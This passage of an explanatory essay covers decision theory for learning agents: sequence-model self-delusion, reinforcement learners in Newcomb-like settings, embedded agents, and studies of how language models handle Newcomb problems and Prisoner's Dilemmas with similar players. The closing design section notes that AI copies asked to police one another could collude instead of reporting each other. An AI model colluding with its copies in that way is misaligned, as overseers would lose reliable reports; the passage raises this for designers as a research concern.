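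| Both changes known at the start | 2 + 3 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 3.2 | 1 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 1.3 |

The older method understates this year's inflation by 0.6 because, under it, the public still expects higher rates next year. A public that understood the new rule would not expect them, and the last row accounts for this. If the surprises are small enough to pass Leeper and Zha's test, ignoring the difference may be reasonable.

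The method depends on two main assumptions. The first is that effects are proportional, so that a deviation twice as large has twice the effect, whatever the state of the economy. The method is therefore better suited to comparing how strongly a bank should react to inflation than to predicting the result of a new inflation target. The second is that policy affects people only through the interest rates they expect, whether those rates come from a rule or from a deviation. This assumption fails if the bank has private information, because a new rule then also changes what people can infer from each rate. The dispute over the Fed information effect is therefore relevant to whether the method works for monetary policy.

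An exact answer also requires evidence on deviations announced for every future date, but economists have good estimates for only a few kinds. So McKay and Wolf choose the combination of known deviations that comes closest to the new rule. They used one series of short-lived rate changes and one of more gradual changes. With these, they could closely reproduce several alternative rules in response to an investment shock, including one that targets total spending in the economy, but not one that keeps the interest rate fixed.

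In a simulated economy where the right answer was known, the full method recovered it and the older one did not. This confirms the mathematics, but the simulated economy was built to satisfy both assumptions. A harder test would be to predict the results of an actual rule change using only deviations that occurred before it, then compare the prediction with what happened.

The method would suit a ferry company planning a new timetable, since passengers care when the boats will sail, not what the timetable reveals about the company. It suits the negotiator less well, because if she adopts a rule of always replying after a week, patient and impatient firms alike will follow it, and a late reply will no longer be evidence of patience. She cannot predict from her past deviations how the other side will respond to that change, however many kinds of delay she has tried.

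## Building learning agents that model their own actions correctly

The negotiator's firm could hand its routine negotiations to software that learns when to reply. The software's designers would have to decide whether it should treat its own replies as values set from outside or as evidence about the people it deals with, and learning systems can go wrong either way.

### How a sequence model mistakes its own outputs for evidence

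A sequence model, such as a language model, learns to predict each item in a record from the items before it. A programmer can turn it into an agent by having it do whatever it predicts an expert would do next. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explained in *Shaking the foundations* why this can fail. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, but not told where the prize is, gives each box a probability of one half and picks one at random. In every record the opened box contained the prize, so after picking, the model predicts a prize with certainty, although it has an even chance of finding the frog.

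The error also occurs when the expert is less reliable. Suppose the firm trains its software on the records of a colleague who could tell which counterparts were in a hurry. He replied late to 90% of those in a hurry and to 10% of the others, and half of all counterparts are in a hurry. A late reply brings a better offer 80% of the time from a counterpart in a hurry and 30% of the time from anyone else. The software, which cannot tell who is in a hurry, happens to reply late, and the offer does not improve. If it treats its own reply as it would treat the colleague's, it calculates

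P(hurry | late, no better offer) = (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.72.

If it treats the reply as an intervention, the factors 0.9 and 0.1 drop out:

P(hurry | do(late), no better offer) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.22.

The disappointing offer is evidence that the counterpart is not in a hurry, but the first calculation gives more weight to the software's own reply. The software then replies late again with probability 0.68, compared with 0.28 after the second calculation. The general repair is again for an agent to learn from the effects of its actions, not from the fact that it took them.

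Ortega and colleagues illustrated the difference with a simulated choice among five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitated an expert who chose the best machine 60% of the time. They ran the model three times for 20 rounds with its past choices treated as evidence, and three times with them treated as interventions. Two of the three evidence runs settled on a bad machine. In the intervention runs, the model chose the best machine in 14 of the 15 final rounds. These six runs only illustrate the mathematics, which does not depend on them.

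The repair is harder to train into a model than to write down. Ortega and colleagues propose a method in which the model chooses its own action and an expert then reveals what they would have done at that point. Training penalises the model for assigning a low probability to the expert's action, whatever the model itself did. An expert must be available to answer, because old records are not enough in general. They don't show what the expert would have done after the model's mistakes. The problem matters less when observations soon reveal the hidden facts, as they would if counterparts usually mentioned their deadlines.

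*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) lists these delusions among the reasons a good predictor of experts usually makes a less capable agent. People seem to avoid them fairly easily. Ortega, Lee and Stocker report a small betting experiment in *Causal Reasoning in a Prediction Task with Hidden Causes*, in which four of the five participants distinguished what they had set themselves from what they had only observed.

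### When the repair gives the wrong answer

Dropping the factors 0.9 and 0.1 was right because nothing connected the software's choice to the counterpart's deadline. Suppose instead that the hidden fact is whether the counterpart has prepared for a late reply. The counterpart runs a copy of the software on the same inputs and prepares only if the copy predicts a late reply. The copy is correct 90% of the time. Before the software finishes computing, it gives a late reply a probability of 0.5. Once it has replied late, the probability that the counterpart was prepared is 0.9. Software that treats its reply as an intervention leaves this probability at 0.5, so it underestimates how often the counterpart is prepared when it replies late.

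This is a mistake under CDT as well as EDT. A CDT agent that takes both of Newcomb's boxes still expects the opaque box to be empty, but does not count this as a reason against taking both. CDT uses interventions to compare options before a choice. After the choice, the agent should treat its action as evidence about the hidden fact only if something connected the two.

The case changes again if the counterpart can read the software's probabilities but cannot foresee the random draw that turns them into a reply. If the software has access to its own probabilities, the reply gives it no further information about the counterpart's preparations. But those preparations depend on the probabilities, so the software's decision rule affects its results separately from the reply it gives.

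### Reinforcement learning when the environment responds to the policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that have earned the highest rewards. As Ortega and colleagues point out, programmers normally leave the agent out of the probabilistic model, which prevents the delusions about boxes and slot machines. But it also means the agent cannot represent how other people respond to its decision rule.

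*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) studies learning agents whose rewards depend on their policy as well as their action. Its example is a trial in which a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. If other drivers don't know which style the car has chosen, the trial may well show that careful driving is better. But once thousands of cars drive carefully and everyone knows it, other drivers cut in front of them, and careful driving loses some of its advantage. The trial measured the effect of an action other drivers couldn't predict, but the manufacturer was choosing a policy they would come to know.

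In their version of Newcomb's problem, if the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, the predictor fills that box with probability p. The opaque box is worth 10 when full, and the transparent box is worth 5.

| Probability of taking one box | Average reward from one box | Average reward from both | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
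| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Bell and colleagues considered value-based learners, which estimate the average reward of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Whatever the current policy, taking both boxes pays 5 more, so the learner shifts towards it. Each shift lowers p and makes both actions pay less, until the learner earns 5 instead of 10.

Their main theorem covers any learner that eventually chooses the actions with the highest estimated value and whose estimates become accurate once its policy converges. If such a learner's policy converges, it must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is at least as good as the alternatives, given that policy. This is close to Jeffrey's test, except that nobody programmed the test into the learner. Taking one box is the best policy but fails the test, so the learner cannot settle on it. However, a learner that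 stops exploring may keep taking one box indefinitely, because it never finds out that taking both would yield 5 more.

A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards change smoothly with the policy, but it may be a poor one. In the earlier game of High and Low, where both players do best by matching on High, always choosing Low is ratifiable if the opponent always uses the same policy as the learner.

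The learner may also fail to converge. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city with probability one half. An epsilon-greedy learner, which nearly always picks the action with the highest estimate and rarely tries another, never has this policy. It can only alternate between nearly always choosing one city and nearly always choosing the other. Its choices may be evenly split over time, but Death reads its current policy, so the learner almost always dies.

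A softmax learner does better because it chooses randomly, with higher probability for actions with higher estimates. Its choices become less random as a parameter called the temperature falls. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version in which the man gets 5 instead of 0 if he meets Death in Aleppo. If he goes there with probability p, Aleppo is worth 10 − 5p and Damascus 10p. These are equal when p = 2/3, which is also the best policy. In at least 20,000 runs for each cooling speed, the learner reliably found this policy when the temperature fell slowly enough, but often missed it when cooling was faster.

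Slow cooling doesn't always make a softmax learner converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy gives each action the same probability. They proved that the learner almost surely never converges, because its estimates push it away whenever it comes near this policy. They suspect, but have not proved, that learning also fails to converge in a more natural game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the learner's own probabilities, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. A learner that mostly plays rock mostly faces rock, so paper looks best, and once it switches to paper, scissors looks best. In five runs with an epsilon-greedy learner, these cycles kept getting longer.

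In Newcomb's problem, the same reinforcement learning algorithm can act like a follower of EDT or of CDT, depending on whether the predictor foresees the action the learner randomly draws or only the probabilities of each action. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, reported that ordinary reinforcement learning reached the solution with the highest expected utility in both Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. This would be expected if the predictor accurately forecasts each action, because one-boxing then pays more on average, and a learner that compares the averages will take one box.

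Even a designer who follows CDT should want a learning method that produces one-boxing if predictors will read the trained policy, because the designer chooses the method before anyone makes a forecast. This holds even though a defender of CDT could say that the learner who takes both boxes has learned the right action.

One solution is to have the learner estimate the value of whole policies. Earlier work usually found that such learners reach the best policy available to them, but Bell and colleagues left open whether the approach was practical. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements a related idea for small problems with a single repeated choice. The agent considers a range of possible probabilities instead of one set, and plans as if it will get the lowest expected reward in that range. This handles rewards that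 depend on the policy, but the implementation is still far from a system that can drive a car or negotiate a contract.

### Agents that include themselves in their models

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes embedded agents. An embedded agent has beliefs about universes, each of which specifies how the agent and everything else behave, so it predicts its own actions along with what it will observe. The paper calls the usual kind of agent decoupled, because it has beliefs about an environment that does not include itself.

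The formal difference is a single factor. Let h be the history so far, a the latest action and e what the agent then observes. A decoupled agent updates the weight of each possible environment ν by

new weight of ν ∝ old weight × ν(e | h, a).

An embedded agent updates the weight of each possible universe ρ by

new weight of ρ ∝ old weight × ρ(a | h) × ρ(e | h, a).

Ortega and colleagues removed the factor ρ(a | h). It caused errors in their examples because the model's hypotheses described an expert who knew where the prize was. An embedded agent with an accurate hypothesis about itself would know that it picks each box with probability one half wherever the prize is, so the factor would be the same for both locations and cancel. But if another agent runs similar software, the factor carries information about what that agent will do.

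Suppose an embedded agent plays Ann and Bob's Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 1, lone defection 3 and lone cooperation 0. It gives probability 0.8 to universes in which the other player makes the same choice and 0.2 to universes in which the other player tosses a coin, and its own choice doesn't help it tell these apart. Then

cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8

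defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

The agent cooperates, as it does whenever the probability of a matching player is above one half. A decoupled agent holds the other player's choice fixed, so it always finds defection better by 1. Meulemans and colleagues accept that their agents follow EDT and argue that this is the rational way for an embedded agent to reason.

They define two equilibria for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with everyone else's. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is the best one given the actual correlations. The idea draws on Spohn's dependency equilibria but adds an account of how agents could reach them by learning.

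That account depends on a condition called a grain of truth, which requires the agent's prior to give nonzero probability to the universe it is actually in. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that decoupled Bayesian agents satisfying the corresponding condition come close to a Nash equilibrium in repeated games. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, and that under further conditions they move towards an embedded equilibrium.

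The condition is hard to meet because every agent must have a hypothesis that describes the others, who are learning about it in turn. Adding one agent's policy to the other's list of hypotheses may change the other's best response to one that is not on the first agent's list. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) solved this for decoupled agents with a mathematical device called a reflective oracle, and Meulemans and colleagues construct an alternative for embedded ones. Their agent starts with a prior that covers every computable universe and favours simple ones. A universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so the prior favours universes with similar agents before the agent has met anyone.

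This explains why an agent might expect others to resemble it, but that expectation could also be a weakness. An agent that starts by cooperating with strangers because it expects them to be similar will lose to dissimilar ones until it has enough evidence about them. A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* notes that a Bayesian agent may fail to learn to act optimally if one wrong action can do permanent damage.

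The agent can also be wrong about actions it never takes. Once it can predict that it will cooperate, it has almost no experience of what others do when it defects, so a subjective equilibrium can rest on a mistaken belief about what they would do. Followers of CDT can also repeat their objection to Spohn's equilibria, which the convergence theorem does not answer because it only describes where evidential reasoning leads. Finally, these universal agents are idealisations that no computer could run in full. Meulemans and colleagues think they are relevant to language models mainly because those models also predict actions and observations together.

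### How language models answer Newcomb-like problems

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published the first large set of test questions on this subject in December 2024. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal study from early 2026, they found that models that reasoned better about decision theory were more likely to take one box, as were models with higher scores on general tests.

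The questions have since become DTBench, which, according to Epoch AI, contains 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about a model's own attitudes. Random guessing scores 40% on the questions with correct answers, and the benchmark's creators believe a perfect reasoner would score close to 100%. Anthropic includes those questions in an index of conceptual reasoning. Accuracy is separate from attitude because a model can correctly work out what CDT recommends and still recommend something else. Few of the attitude questions distinguish EDT from FDT, so a high "EDT" score mostly shows that a model rejects CDT.

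Some attitude questions also involve more than decision theory. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's documentation for one of its models, quotes a question about an assistant who notices that a user's training program will make an AI agent behave more as CDT recommends. Claude Opus 4.7 was asked four times whether the assistant must warn the user, and it answered no all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, but it could equally reflect a view about when assistants should interrupt people.

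The informal study asked seven leading models for their own answers to Newcomb's problem, and all seven took one box. When the million was replaced with $1,001, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both. The study suggests that models which kept to one box were more principled. The arithmetic points the other way if the predictor is 99% accurate:

one box: 0.99 × $1,001 ≈ $991

both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 ≈ $1,010.

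EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend taking both boxes here. Under EDT, taking one box is better only if the predictor's accuracy is above about 99.95%. Grok 4 calculated roughly these figures and still took one box, which looks more like repeating a famous answer than applying any of the three theories.

In another of the study's cases, which resembles Cheryl's bananas, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Every model that answered chose to smoke. Smoking and one-boxing together fit FDT, though an EDT follower who accepts Eells and Price's defence could give the same answers. The study used only a few prompts per model, and its problems are widely discussed online, so it is better evidence of what was in the models' training data than of how they would act.

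### What models do when the other player is similar

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a Prisoner's Dilemma and told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%. They sampled each decision ten times. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

| Models | Response to stated similarity |
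|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0%, and always cooperate from somewhere between 60% and 80% upwards |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defects, even at 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most at 80% similarity (70% of the time), then falls back to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions at every level, with slightly more cooperation as similarity rises |

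The models' written reasoning suggests why. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence, as CDT does. Other models treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and chose the action with the higher expected payoff. The models rarely appealed to the players' joint welfare, so they seem to have cooperated because they calculated that it would raise their own expected payoff.

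Given a score of 60%, a model must still assume what the other player does in the remaining 40% of cases. In Ann and Bob's game, if the other player does the opposite in those cases, cooperating is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and defecting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. If the other player defects in those cases, cooperating is still worth 1.2 but defecting is worth only 1. Two models that reason in the same way can therefore choose differently because they make different assumptions about those cases. Most models in the study assumed that the other player would defect.

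Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium based on this reasoning. Everyone starts from the same strategy, and a player who considers changing it expects each other player to make the same change with probability b. The strategy is an equilibrium if, on that assumption, no player expects to gain by changing it. When b is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium, and when b is 1, everyone must use the best strategy that all can share. In Ann and Bob's game, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when b is at least one half. Among n players, the loss compared with the best shared strategy is at most the range of a player's payoffs multiplied by 1 − bⁿ⁻¹. With b = 0.95, the maximum loss is 5% of the range for two players but 37% for ten, which fits their finding that models cooperate less in larger groups.

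Less reassuringly, some models responded to poor evidence of similarity. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. It made little difference whether a score came from moral dilemmas, science questions or personality tests, although agreement about chemistry is weak evidence of agreement about cooperation. When models read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they systematically rated it as high. Kundu and colleagues also cite Za, Panos and Cuheln's finding that cooperation depends on whether models expect the other player to reason as they do, not on whether it is the same model. Several of the nine models are small or old, and stronger ones may be harder to sway with a meaningless number.

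### Training that rewards defection against copies

Developers can change these tendencies without meaning to. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 answers, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average.

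Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperator meets 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors, and scores (11 − 4)/15 ≈ 0.47. Each defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 other defectors, and scores 24/15 = 1.6. Defectors score above the average of 0.75, so training makes defection more likely. This continues until all the answers defect and score 0, although each would have scored 1 if all had cooperated. The procedure compares actions while holding the rest of the group fixed, and leads to the same kind of result as Bell and colleagues' learners.

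The training also changed Kimi's answers about decision theory in general. It became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On DTBench, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples.

One reader argued that even FDT should probably recommend defection in this set-up. This argument has some merit, because an answer is reinforced only if it beats the group's average. If all 16 copies make the same choice, none is reinforced, whatever the choice. The game described in the prompts therefore differed from the one scored in training. The experimenters chose conditions that would make the effect easy to find, and say that developers are very unlikely to train released models exactly this way. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each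 stated a preference for FDT in all 100 samples.

### Checks for a designer

An agent's model of its actions should match how training assigned them. If the agent learned from experts who knew things it does not, it should treat its own outputs as interventions. A designer can test this by changing one of the agent's past actions in a record, keeping all the observations the same, and asking the agent for its estimate of the hidden fact. For the software that imitated the experienced colleague, a different reply should not by itself change the estimate of whether a counterpart is in a hurry. But if the counterpart forecast the reply, a different reply should change the software's estimate of whether the counterpart prepared for it.

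If the training data come from random assignments, the designer needs to know who could have foreseen them. A predictor with access to the random seed violates MacDermott and colleagues' condition on such trials, which applies to software too. The scoring also matters. Oesterheld (2019) shows that when an overseer rewards an agent according to the expected value of its actions, the result depends on both the agent's decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate that value. An agent built to follow EDT may therefore behave as CDT recommends if its overseer scores each action as an independent intervention.

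If other agents can see the learning agent's weights or logs, the designer should compare policies and give the others time to adapt to each one, as they would to a fleet of careful cars. Even if the code is unreadable, anyone who can run the agent many times can estimate how likely it is to take each action. If the agent needs to be unpredictable, it should draw its random numbers where others can't see them. The designer should also decide whether copies of the agent should cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues point out that some safety proposals have AI systems police one another and rely on each having a reason to report the others. Agents that cooperate with their copies could collude instead.

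One test is whether the agent's behaviour changes when it is told that something predicts it. The agent can be told this even when no predictor exists, so the designer should vary separately whether the agent is told about a predictor and whether there is one.

| | Nothing predicts the agent | A predictor simulates the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is not told | Normal behaviour | Shows whether it can learn from its results that something predicts it |
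| The agent is told | Shows whether a false claim can manipulate it | Shows whether it uses true information well |

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, describes environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done. These suit the right-hand column. For the left-hand column, the designer can withhold the similarity score or make it random, as Kundu and colleagues do. Varying the payoffs in each condition is also useful, because an agent that takes one box both for $1,000,000 and for $1,001, with a predictor it knows to be 99% accurate, has not learned why the prediction matters.
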